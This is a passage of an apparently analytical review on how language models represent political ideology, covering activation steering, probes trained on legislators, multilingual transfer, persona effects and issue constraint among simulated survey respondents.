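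In the first task, the steered models judged whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most statements conservative when Zhang steered it strongly to the left, and most of the same statements liberal when it was steered strongly to the right. It behaved as if it were judging the statements relative to its own position, which steering had moved. Qwen mostly did the same, but Llama 3.1 mostly did the opposite and labelled more statements liberal when steered left.

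Zhang measured these effects by correlating steering strength with the average label, using between 8 and 96 attention heads. Each correlation rests on only seven steering strengths, so values between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be chance. Leaving those out, the signs are consistent within each model: negative in Llama 2 and Qwen, and positive in Llama 3.1. (The label coding that the paper describes would reverse these signs, but Llama 2's labels support the reading given here.)

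The paper suggests that Llama 3.1 represents its own ideology and the bias it perceives in others on the same axis. A simpler explanation may be that steering the model left makes it more likely to output the word "liberal", whatever the question. Asking the model to choose between neutral labels, such as A and B, would help distinguish these explanations.

In the second task, the models chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump while answering as a liberal or a conservative. As a liberal, they almost always chose Biden, and steering had little effect. As a conservative, their choices varied more, but steering did not reliably move them in the expected direction. In Llama 2, steering right made a vote for Biden more likely. In the third task, Llama 2 alone rewrote the 240 statements to be politically neutral. Steering left or right shifted the rewrites in the same direction. One leftward rewrite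 of a statement about transgender rights added a reference to "systemic oppression".

The 2025 paper concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate structures, based on the gap between bias detection and voting. Zhang's 2026 thesis repeats these text experiments but concludes that models have learned "a single, shared representational dimension". It adds the image tests and gives more weight to how many tasks respond to the same direction. The thesis also suggests other reasons why the votes barely moved. Telling the model that it is a liberal may fix its political position so firmly that steering adds little, and training to be helpful and inoffensive may favour Biden.

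An even simpler explanation for the weak effect on votes may be that some of the prompts ask whom a liberal would most likely vote for. The answer is Biden whatever the model's own politics, so a model with a single political axis could answer correctly however far a researcher steered it. The weak effect is therefore poor evidence that the model has several ideological dimensions.

Success on bias detection and rewriting doesn't show that the model has a single left–right axis, because both tasks could respond to a direction that blends several issues. The three tasks involve different activities but don't differ in which issue they cover, so comparing them can show how widely a direction affects behaviour but not how many issues it represents.

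Zhang pooled all six issues in the reported correlations, but the released statements are labelled by issue. Calculating the effect for each issue would show whether steering changes judgements about aid to Ukraine as much as judgements about abortion. A more direct test would train one direction on the statements about domestic issues and another on those about foreign issues, then steer with each and measure its effect on both groups.

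## Does the axis stay the same across countries and adopted viewpoints?

Most of the evidence so far concerns American politics, in English, in models that were not told to take a side. A general left–right direction should also order politicians from other countries from left to right and work in other languages. Researchers have found signs of both, but have not run the most direct tests. They have also found that the angles between political directions and those for other concepts change when a model adopts a partisan viewpoint.

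### From Congress to the European Parliament

Nourji repeated Kim and colleagues' experiment with 695 members of the 1999–2004 European Parliament from 15 countries. The labels were left–right scores that Hix and his co-authors had estimated from roll-call votes with a version of NOMINATE. The prompt kept the American wording but called each person a politician in the European Parliament.

| Model | Best head, US Congress | Best head, European Parliament | Similarity of head rankings |
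|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.415 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.881 | 0.667 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.833 | 0.458 | 0.88 |

The probes ranked European politicians better than chance but much less accurately than American ones. Even Llama 3.1's best head scored below the 0.75 expected from a crude division into left and right. A probe that separated the Parliament's political groups but ordered the members of each at random would score 0.96 if there were five groups of equal size that did not overlap. The models therefore seem to associate many of these names with no clear political position.

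A likely reason for the low scores is that English text contains less about a typical member of the European Parliament than about a US senator, and much of what people write about European politicians is in other languages. Broader multilingual training may have helped Llama 3.1, but Qwen 2.5 has similarly broad training and did little better than Llama 2. The age of the parliament does not explain the low scores, because Nourji also tested three Congresses from the same years, and their best heads scored between 0.80 and 0.87.

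Nationality could explain part of the European signal. A name may suggest that a politician is Italian or Swedish, and if one country's members lean right, a probe can gain accuracy from nationality alone. Ranking each country's members separately would remove this effect, and Nourji recommends analysing countries one at a time.

### Shared heads and shared directions

The last column of the table compares which attention heads did best. Nourji scored every head on both parliaments, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.85 to 0.92, not far below the 0.95 to 0.99 between different Congresses. With shuffled labels, it stayed below 0.25.

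The name-only control, in which the model reverses the letters of an American lawmaker's name, helps show how much of this overlap comes from the names. Its head rankings correlated at 0.48 to 0.62 with those from the political prompts. Names alone therefore reproduce a good part of the pattern, and the political prompts add something that the two parliaments share.

That addition may not be political. The prompts for the two parliaments are almost identical and end with the same words, whereas the control sets a different task and ends differently. Some heads may carry facts about a named person to the end of the parliamentary prompt, and they would rank highly for both parliaments whatever those facts were. Researchers could test this by keeping the political prompt and training probes to predict something else, such as each politician's age. If the same heads ranked highest, the ranking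 would be weak evidence about ideology.

Even heads that specialise in politics could use different directions for the two parliaments, because each head in Llama 2 7B produces 128 numbers, which leaves room for many directions.

To test for a shared direction, researchers could apply the probe trained on Congress to European politicians without retraining it, as Kim and colleagues did with news outlets. If the direction is the same, the American probe should rank Europeans about as well as the European probes do. It might do better, because it was trained on a clearer signal. The European probes' correlations fell by 0.08 to 0.17 from the members used for training to new ones, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for Congress. If the directions are unrelated, the American probe's correlation should be about zero.

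### The second dimension

Nourji used only the first dimension of each parliament's scores, leaving out the European Parliament's second dimension, which reflects support for European integration. No published study appears to have trained a probe on either parliament's second dimension. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places 42 models on both congressional dimensions, but it uses their answers about how they would vote, not their activations.

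The European Parliament would suit such a test well. Between 1999 and 2004, British Conservatives and German Christian Democrats sat in the same centre-right group but disagreed about European integration. Researchers could remove the left–right direction and check whether a new probe still distinguished supporters of integration from opponents within a group. If it did, and it also worked within each country, that would be good evidence that the model represents politicians along more than one dimension. A failure would be weaker evidence against this, because the models contain so little information about many of these politicians that even the left–right signal is weak.

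### Political directions in other languages

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) tested whether political directions from English text work in other languages. They took the difference between Llama 3.1 8B's average activations on liberal and conservative English texts and added it to the 256 attention heads that best separated the two. This steering moved the model's answers on the Political Compass test in the intended direction in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

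Steering also made many answers unusable in some languages. At medium strength, liberal steering raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, and conservative steering raised it in Romanian from 2.9 to 25.6. Missing answers can shift the result by themselves, because the scoring formula adds a constant to each axis. A test with no usable answers would score 0.38 on the economic axis and 2.41 on the social one, which is slightly to the right and somewhat authoritarian. If the scoring skipped unusable answers, they could account for part of Romanian's conservative shift. This problem affects Slovenian less, since it had about one unusable answer or fewer at the same strength.

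Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bias Beyond Borders* that political directions do not line up across languages. In Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B, they rotated each language's activations to match the English ones and steered every language along a common direction. This reduced political bias more evenly than steering each language along its own direction. Misaligned directions would explain the improvement, but the new method also adjusted the steering strength to the model's confidence, which could also have helped.

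Nadeem and colleagues also compared how well the directions separated opposing statements in five European languages. Separation was best in German and French and worst in English. But good separation in two languages does not show that they share a direction. A transfer table with languages in place of issues would test whether they do.

Studies suggest that models' political answers largely carry over between Western European languages. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) asked six models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting guides, in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. The answers differed little between languages, except on a few issues such as environmental protection. When the researchers used English party manifestos to train two models to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers, the models'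 answers moved by nearly the same amount in all five languages. As with training on a single issue, this could mean that the languages share a left–right direction or that the models learned to imitate a left-wing or right-wing character.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found larger differences. They gave the Political Compass test to five models, including GPT-5.2, in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order when the test was in Spanish or French instead of English. Most of the larger shifts also appeared with a second, independent translation of the questions.

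*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) compares models in 14 languages and reports that changing the language often moved their political compass positions by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. A model playing a left-wing libertarian still landed closer to the libertarian left corner than to the authoritarian right. The paper infers that models apply a broadly shared ideological representation in every language.

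The two results are compatible. In English, the five models' economic scores differed by 0.58 points on average, while switching to Spanish moved a model's score by 0.80 on average. Shifts of that size can easily reorder models that are close together without mixing up characters from opposite corners of the compass.

Another of Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results is weak evidence that the number of dimensions depends on the language. Across repeated runs of the five models, the correlation between economic and social scores was 0.23 in English, 0.87 in Spanish and 0.93 in French. The high figures come almost entirely from GPT-3.5, the oldest model, which was much closer to the centre than the others on both axes in Spanish and French. The other four models' average positions have a correlation of about 0.05 in French and −0.76 in Spanish, but four models are too few for either figure to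 mean much. These correlations also compare models with one another, so they cannot show how any single model relates economic and social issues.

### Parties that do not fit the American axis

In countries with many parties, the main political division may not resemble the American one. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, 2026) gave four OpenAI models descriptions of 3,880 Czech survey respondents. The descriptions covered age, education, income and similar characteristics, but not opinions on issues. The models estimated how likely each person was to have voted for each party in the 2021 election.

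The predicted votes formed two blocs. In GPT-4o's predictions, support for ANO, a populist party, correlated positively with support for the nationalist SPD (0.65) and the Communists (0.53), and negatively with support for an alliance of the Pirate Party and local mayors (−0.81). This puts the Communists and the SPD on the same side, whereas an American liberal–conservative scale would put them at opposite ends.

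GPT-4o therefore reproduced a division that cuts across the usual economic left and right. But this division may reflect what the model learned about voters rather than about ideology. ANO, the SPD and the Communists all draw on older, less educated and poorer voters, so the correlations could arise even if the model does not represent the parties' policies. Neruda and colleagues also used the predictions to place the parties on a two-dimensional map, which roughly matched experts' ratings of their policies except for Spolu, a centre-right coalition. They chose two dimensions in advance, so the match does not show how many the model uses.

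*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also assumes two axes, one economic and one running from green and libertarian views to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist ones. The study had models vote on motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, and placed the models among the real parties. In all three countries, the models were centre-left and moderately towards the green and libertarian end.

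Its more useful result for probing is that the parties' votes alone recovered between 81 and 97 per cent of the variation in experts' ratings on the two axes. Researchers could therefore label parties on both axes and train a separate probe for each axis. Parties that are left-wing on economics but traditional on culture would be especially informative, because that combination is rare in today's Congress.

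### When the model takes a side

The effect of language can depend on the viewpoint a model adopts. Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated their test with five Argentine political identities, including Peronist and libertarian. Qwen 2.5's scores differed robustly between languages under four of the five identities, but not by default.

Kozlowski and colleagues examined how adopting a viewpoint changes a model's activations. They built 33 scales, such as good–bad, soft–hard and collective–individual, each from the average difference between ten pairs of opposite words. They built each scale four times, giving the model no persona or that of a helpful assistant, a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. In Llama 3.1 8B, words' positions on the liberal–conservative and good–bad scales were unrelated by default but strongly related under the two partisan personas, with opposite signs.

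The angles between the scales' directions changed too. The table gives some cosines from layer 24 of the same model.

| Ends of the two scales | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| liberal and good | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| hard and conservative | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| hard and good | −0.02 | 0.29 |
| hard and strong | 0.26 | 0.55 |

These changes can affect how many dimensions a researcher counts. In a component analysis of only the soft–hard and liberal–conservative directions, without subtracting their average, the main component would account for 54 per cent under the liberal persona and 70 per cent under the conservative one. The liberal result looks like two separate axes, while the conservative result suggests a substantial shared component.

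The table shows some of the largest changes. Across all 528 pairs of scales, the average change in cosine between the two partisan personas was only about 0.10. It was half that when the researchers averaged the activations over the words of the prompt instead of using only the last token. Most of the model's concepts kept roughly the same relations to one another, but the liberal–conservative direction changed by far the most.

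The changes were similar in eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, from four developers. For each model, the researchers subtracted the cosines under the conservative persona from those under the liberal one. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between models. Few other results on political geometry cover models well above 8 billion parameters.

The changes also resemble differences between liberals' and conservatives' own writing. Kozlowski and colleagues trained word2vec, an older method that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers, on about 69 million words of liberal news, podcasts and campaign emails, and separately on the same amount of conservative material. The differences between the liberal and conservative representations correlated with the differences between the personas at 0.64 on average. A short instruction therefore seems to make a model use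 associations it learned from one side's text.

Those associations also affect the model's answers. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B along one scale and measured the spillover, meaning the change in its ratings on another scale, as in the earlier work without personas. Under the liberal persona, the spillover correlated at 0.59 with that persona's own cosines and at 0.44 with the conservative persona's. Under the conservative persona, it correlated at 0.74 with that persona's own cosines and at 0.57 with the liberal persona's.

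The angle between two political directions therefore describes a model in a particular context. None of the 33 scales is a policy issue, so the effect of a persona on the angle between tax and abortion is unknown. But a persona's approval of one political side could be enough to make the two directions more alike. Suppose the directions are at right angles by default, and a liberal persona tilts the left-wing end of each towards "good", so that each has a cosine of 0.45 with the "good" direction. If they share nothing else, their cosine with each other becomes 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. A conservative persona that tilted both right-wing ends towards "good" by the same amount would also give 0.20.

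A researcher who used only partisan personas would then find a shared component that looked like a left–right axis but represented approval of the model's adopted side. The researcher could tell the two apart by removing the good–bad direction before measuring the angle, or by repeating the measurement with no persona.

This could complicate comparisons between existing studies. Kim and colleagues recorded activations just before the model spoke for a named politician, which is close to asking it to adopt a persona. Hu and colleagues recorded activations on written statements without asking the model to speak for anyone. If the two methods produced different results about how unified a model's politics is, the difference in context could be part of the reason, even with the same model and issues.

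## Do models tie issues together more tightly than people do?

When a language model plays a series of survey respondents, the simulated respondents' opinions on different issues correlate much more closely than real people's do. It is harder to say whether a model's own opinions are unusually connected, because constraint, as Converse defined it, is a property of a group. Measuring it means comparing many people to see, for example, whether their views on tax predict their views on abortion, and a model answering for itself provides only one set of answers.

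Researchers can count how many of a model's answers fall on the same political side, but a high count shows only a consistent lean, because the model could have learned a left-wing position on each issue separately. They can also treat many models as respondents and correlate their scores, although models that share training text and methods are not independent. Or they can prompt one model to answer as hundreds of different people, but then the correlations show how the model predicts a person's opinions from a description. All of these comparisons use answers, so they cannot reveal how many political directions a model has in its activations.

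### Models as legislators, judges and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 measures as if they were members of the House of Representatives. It then used W-NOMINATE to place 42 of the models on the same two-dimensional map as 1,327 real legislators. On the first axis, the models filled most of the gap between the parties, to the left of the typical Republican. The paper interprets the second axis as civil rights and social justice, and concludes that the models were more liberal on it than most Democrats. However, its description of this axis is inconsistent. It calls the positive end conservative, but then places most of the models above the Republicans and describes those models as liberal.

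Part of the second axis may also simply separate models from legislators. W-NOMINATE uses this axis to predict votes that the first axis gets wrong. Forty-two models that vote like one another but follow neither party would account for nearly a tenth of the votes on a typical House bill, perhaps enough to affect the second axis in this way. Fitting the map to the legislators alone and adding the models afterwards would test this.

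The researchers also measured how consistently models and people took one side. They coded each answer +1 or −1 and calculated the variance. If a share *p* of the answers falls on one side, the variance is 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for perfect consistency and 1 for an even split. The last column of the table shows the shares calculated from the published variances with this formula.

| Group | Material | Variance | Share of answers on the main side |
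|---|---|---|---|
| Median legislator | bills | 0.19 | 95% |
| Median model | bills | 0.66 | 79% |
| Median justice | Supreme Court cases | 0.30 | 92% |
| Median model | Supreme Court cases | 0.99 | 55% |
| Median voter | 46 survey questions | 0.79 | 73% |
| Strong partisans (average) | 46 survey questions | 0.61 | 81% |
| Models (average) | 46 survey questions | 0.60 | 82% |

On the survey questions, the models were about as consistent as strong partisans. The median voter was less consistent, although the abstract likens the models to moderate voters. On bills and court cases, the models were far less consistent than legislators and justices. The comparison is loose, because the researchers scored people on how often they voted with their own side and models on which party's majority they matched. The researchers suggest that a description of a bill rarely makes clear which vote is the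 liberal one. A model could represent the left–right direction well and still vote erratically if it couldn't tell where the bill lay along it.

The models' positions varied a good deal across the survey's eight issue areas. About half of their positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On health care, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were to the left of strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most were between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. This pattern doesn't follow the usual split between economic and social issues, since spending and taxes are both economic issues but fall into different groups. Mistral Large was liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

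Some models' positions relative to the others also changed with their role. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models when voting as a legislator and among the most liberal when answering as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. A model's position on a left–right axis fitted to one kind of material therefore may not predict its position on an axis fitted to another. The paper does not report how the models' scores on different survey issues correlate, but the researchers have published each model's score on each issue, so the correlations would be easy to calculate.

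### Simulated survey respondents

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) compared constraint in real and simulated populations in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They described each respondent from three American surveys to a model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and had the model answer the same questions the respondent had answered. One survey, of online workers, covered climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The General Social Survey questions covered redistribution, crime and guns, abortion and sexual morality, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions. The third survey covered federal spending in five areas.

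The table gives each result as a multiple of the value among real respondents, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Model | Survey | Correlation between issue areas | Variation explained by party | Spread of opinion within parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | online workers | 1.73 | 3.18 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | General Social Survey | 2.36 | 2.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | federal spending | 1.58 | 2.74 | 0.87 |
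| Gemma 4 26B | online workers | 2.80 | 4.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 26B | General Social Survey | 3.23 | 3.21 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 4 26B | federal spending | 2.04 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | online workers | 4.65 | 7.56 | 0.41 |

When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio for correlations was between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance cannot explain the excess. GPT-6.1 Sol's figure may overstate how much it differs from the other models, because it answered all of a person's questions at once, which could have made its answers more consistent. The researchers read the open models' answers one question at a time.

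Random error does not explain this gap, although it does lower the correlations among real people's answers, as Achen argued about Converse's data. Most of the online workers answered the same questions again ten days later, so the researchers could compare their reliability with the models'. Gemma's simulated people were about as reliable as real ones. Qwen's were only about half as reliable, so error should have lowered their correlations more. When the researchers made Qwen's answers almost as reliable as people's, the gap between Qwen and people grew.

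Party explains only part of the excess. The researchers adjusted the simulated answers so that the distribution of opinion within each party matched the real one. For the online workers' questions, Gemma's correlations were still 2.03 times the human level. Qwen's were 1.21 times, or 1.66 times once its answers were about as reliable as people's. The remaining excess must come from simulated people of the same party differing too consistently across issues. The stated ideology probably causes this, since it lets the model separate moderate from very conservative Republicans on every issue at once.

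Making the simulated people more random reduces the correlations but also makes their answers less consistent. Bang and colleagues tried higher sampling temperatures, which make a model's choices more random, as well as life stories and a reminder that real people often hold mixed views. With Qwen, these changes brought the correlations close to the human level on some measures, but the simulated people then gave answers on opposite sides of the scale in 15 to 18 per cent of repeated questions, compared with 8 per cent for real people.

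Giving each simulated person lasting characteristics worked better. The researchers assigned each one a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and departures from their party's usual position on particular issues. Following Converse, they gave more of these departures to simulated people with little interest in politics. After further adjustments to make the answers consistent and match published poll totals, Qwen's correlations were 1.10 times the human level and its answers were 95 per cent as reliable as people's.

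Bang and colleagues had to name every issue area in the prompt, because a stated departure on one issue did not carry over to issues they left out. The model could evidently treat someone as unusually conservative on climate without making her more conservative on taxes. This is some evidence that a model can keep issues separate when a prompt gives it reason to. But the prompt also stated the person's party and ideology, so the model had less need to infer her other views from her view on climate.

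### Typical answers and missing individuals

A simulated population can show too much constraint even if the model connects the issues correctly. Suppose that a person's profile accounts for 20 per cent of the variation in real opinions on each issue and pushes opinions on all issues the same way, while the rest of the variation is independent from issue to issue. Any two issues then have a correlation of 0.20. If a model preserves the effect of the profile but removes most of the variation among people with the same profile, so that the profile accounts for 70 per cent of the variation in simulated opinions, the correlation rises to 0.70.

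Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar pattern in Europe. They built 14,000 simulated people from respondents in 28 countries and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as those people. The profiles explained 19 per cent of the variation in the real answers, but 70 per cent in Gemini's and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. The simulated answers were closer than the real ones to what a typical person with the same profile would say, and their correlations with the answers of the individual respondents were only 0.28 and 0.26.

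The researchers also calculated an effective number of dimensions, which was 9.67 for real people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. Their measure, the participation ratio, depends on how evenly the variation is spread over the principal components. If the researchers standardised the answers first, it equals

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *m*]

where *n* is the number of questions and *m* is the average squared correlation between two of them. With 15 questions, the three results correspond to typical correlations of 0.20 for real people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini.

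The figure of nearly ten dimensions therefore mostly reflects weak correlations between answers, not ten meaningful axes. Fifteen questions that all depended weakly on one left–right axis would score close to 15 on this measure.

Suchecki and Florès also studied which parts of a profile the models used. Personal values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third in real people's. The most influential detail was usually the one closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld it, the second most influential detail became the most influential on 13 of the 15 questions. The models thus seem to have relied on the details relevant to each question rather than always on a single left–right position, though those details may themselves be correlated.

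### Chile, France and Brazil

In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used the choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians had made between pairs of policy proposals. They had open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families choose between the same pairs on each person's behalf. The prompts described the person and, in most conditions, gave the number the person had chosen on a left–right scale.

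The researchers used people's choices to place them on a two-dimensional map, putting those who made similar choices near each other. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions was only 0.4 to 10.5 per cent of the human variance. This means the simulated people differed less from one another, not that their views on different issues were more tightly linked. If everyone gave identical answers, there would be no differences to correlate.

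Some evidence on constraint comes from Qwen3-32B, which answered as the Chilean participants. The variance in its simulated people's positions was 6.2 per cent of the human figure, so they were spread about a quarter as widely. But the distance between the average left-winger and the average right-winger was 59 per cent of the human distance. Relative to the overall spread, the left–right gap was therefore about 2.4 times as large as among real Chileans. A classifier given the simulated people's map positions and demographic details could tell left from right 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 67.4 per cent for real people.

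That division came from the number in the prompt. When the researchers left it out and gave only demographic details, the classifier did slightly worse than always guessing the larger group, so the models' choices revealed little about left and right.

The models' choices also depended on whether the prompt explained what the number meant. The original prompts did not label the scale. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia told Qwen3-32B that the ends of the scale meant extreme left and extreme right, between 20 and 28 per cent of its choices changed. They measured how strongly each proposal divided left-wing from right-wing people, and correlated this with the same measure for the model.

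| Country | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | −0.44 | 0.41 |
| France | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Brazil | 0.41 | 0.77 |

In Chile, the prompt with an unlabelled scale produced a division roughly opposite to the real one, perhaps because the model treated low numbers as right-wing. A researcher who used only that prompt could have concluded that the model had little information about Chilean politics. Yet labelling the scale made individual choices only 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate, and the simulated people remained far too similar. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed between 12 and 31 per cent of choices in the main experiments, so some of the models' apparent policy preferences came from the order of the proposals.

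### Do economic and social scores move together?

The Political Compass test scores economic and social positions separately, so researchers can check whether the two shift together. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, had seven open models take the test while playing 200,000 invented people. They repeated the test after adding the label "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description. The table shows how far the average scores moved. Positive numbers mean a shift to the right on economics or towards authority on social questions.

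| Model | "Right-authoritarian": economic | Social | "Left-libertarian": economic | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
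| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

The two scores moved together under the first label, but that label told the models to move on both axes. Under the second label, three of the four small models became more libertarian on social questions but more right-wing on economics, despite the word "left", while the larger models moved as instructed. In the United States, "libertarian" usually describes people who favour free markets, so the three small models may have responded to that familiar meaning instead of combining the two parts of the label.

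A label that mentioned only economics would be a better test. The closest equivalent is the earlier audit, which used personas that said nothing about social questions. Models' social positions still varied with the persona.

Changing the language tests the same thing without stating a political position. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found high correlations across five models, but these depended largely on one model, so comparing each model with itself is more informative. Switching from English to Spanish or French moved both scores in the same direction in eight of ten cases. The count was also eight with independent translations of the test, and it was ten when the researchers reworded the questions in all three languages.

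Those thirty comparisons involve only five models, and some of the shifts were tiny. The shifts could also be explained without a shared axis. In English, all five models were on the economic left and the libertarian side. If a translation only made a model choose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" more often, both scores would tend to move further from the centre, and if it made the answers milder, both would tend to move closer. Checking whether the models' answers became more extreme as well as more left-wing would help distinguish these explanations.

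### The argument from training text

Simulated voters may have such orderly opinions because models learn from people who write about politics, who probably know better than most voters which positions go together. This is an inference, since none of the studies of simulated respondents described above compared constraint in a model's training text with constraint in the public.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) classified samples of the text used to train three families of open models. About 5.4 per cent of the documents used in the main stage of training leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. The researchers also measured how far the documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules.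 The balance of support and opposition in the documents correlated strongly with the positions the models expressed (0.88 on average).

That correlation is limited evidence about links between issues. Some of the eight policies are left-wing and others right-wing, so a left-leaning collection of text will generally support the first group and oppose the second. A left-leaning model will do the same, so the two will correlate strongly even if the issues aren't linked in either. It would be more useful to know whether documents that support a larger welfare state also tend to support looser migration rules. Ceron and colleagues' method classifies each document on all eight policies, so their data could help answer this, but they report only the totals for each policy.

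Left-leaning documents also focused more on minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more on taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model could learn from this which subjects each side cares about, even if no single writer in its training data took positions on all of them.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* compares three models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The base versions, which had only learned to predict text, gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. The instruction-tuned versions were as consistent as strong partisans. These results complicate the argument that political writing alone makes a model consistent, because the base versions should then have been consistent too.

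A modified version of the argument can still fit this result. Nothing requires a base model to answer as the same person each time, so it may draw one answer from left-wing text and the next from right-wing text. Instruction tuning could make it answer consistently as one kind of speaker, whose opinions would then follow the pattern in the text. Models can certainly reproduce both sides' associations, since Kozlowski and colleagues found in persona experiments that a short instruction could elicit either set. One could test this explanation by giving base models a passage by an identifiable liberal or conservative before each question and checking whether their answers became as consistent as a strong partisan's.

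Models may also learn to tie issues together from political text that describes what Democrats or Republicans think as groups. They could learn these generalisations without reading any writer whose own opinions are consistent. Bang and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation slightly better than the one based on consistent writers. When they removed people's stated departures on particular issues but still told the models how interested each person was in politics, the simulated correlations matched the real ones less well. If the models had learned how engaged and disengaged people differ, knowing that someone rarely follows politics might have been enough to preserve the match.

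### Do news articles keep to one side?

News articles provide a partial test of whether political text ties issues together. For *Political Ideology and Polarization* (Sinno, Oviedo and colleagues, 2021), trained annotators read 175 American articles about the federal budget, published between 1947 and 1975. They labelled each of 721 paragraphs as liberal, conservative or neutral on whichever of economic, social and foreign policy it discussed.

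In 78.3 per cent of the articles, at least two labels pointed in different directions. Sinno and colleagues counted neutral as a direction, however, so an article with one liberal paragraph and one neutral paragraph counted as mixed. In these mixed articles, 43 per cent of the labels were neutral. The 78.3 per cent figure is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that news training data mixes issues freely.

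The articles were more uniform than chance would make them. They averaged about seven labels each. If seven labels were independent and occurred in the same proportions as in the mixed articles, fewer than 1 per cent of articles would have the same label throughout. About 22 per cent did, although some were probably short articles with few labels.

The annotators also labelled the policies discussed and ignored the journalist's opinion, so a report that quoted both parties would look mixed even if everyone in it was consistent. One article about Lyndon Johnson's anti-poverty programme opened with the defence secretary's support for it, which the annotators labelled liberal on both economic and social policy. They labelled a later paragraph quoting Republican objections conservative on both. Within single paragraphs, labels on different subjects more often fell on the same side. A model could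 therefore learn two consistent sets of positions from a single article.

The evidence for a general claim about training text is thin. Annotators often disagreed before they discussed their labels, especially on social policy. The articles also come from decades when race divided the Democratic Party and the parties' positions were less aligned across issues than they are now. Even then, economic, social and foreign positions were mostly positively correlated in the right-leaning newspapers until the late 1960s, while the correlations elsewhere fluctuated. Recent opinion writing would be a better test if annotators recorded each writer's own position on every issue and compared the correlations with those in a survey of the public from the same years.
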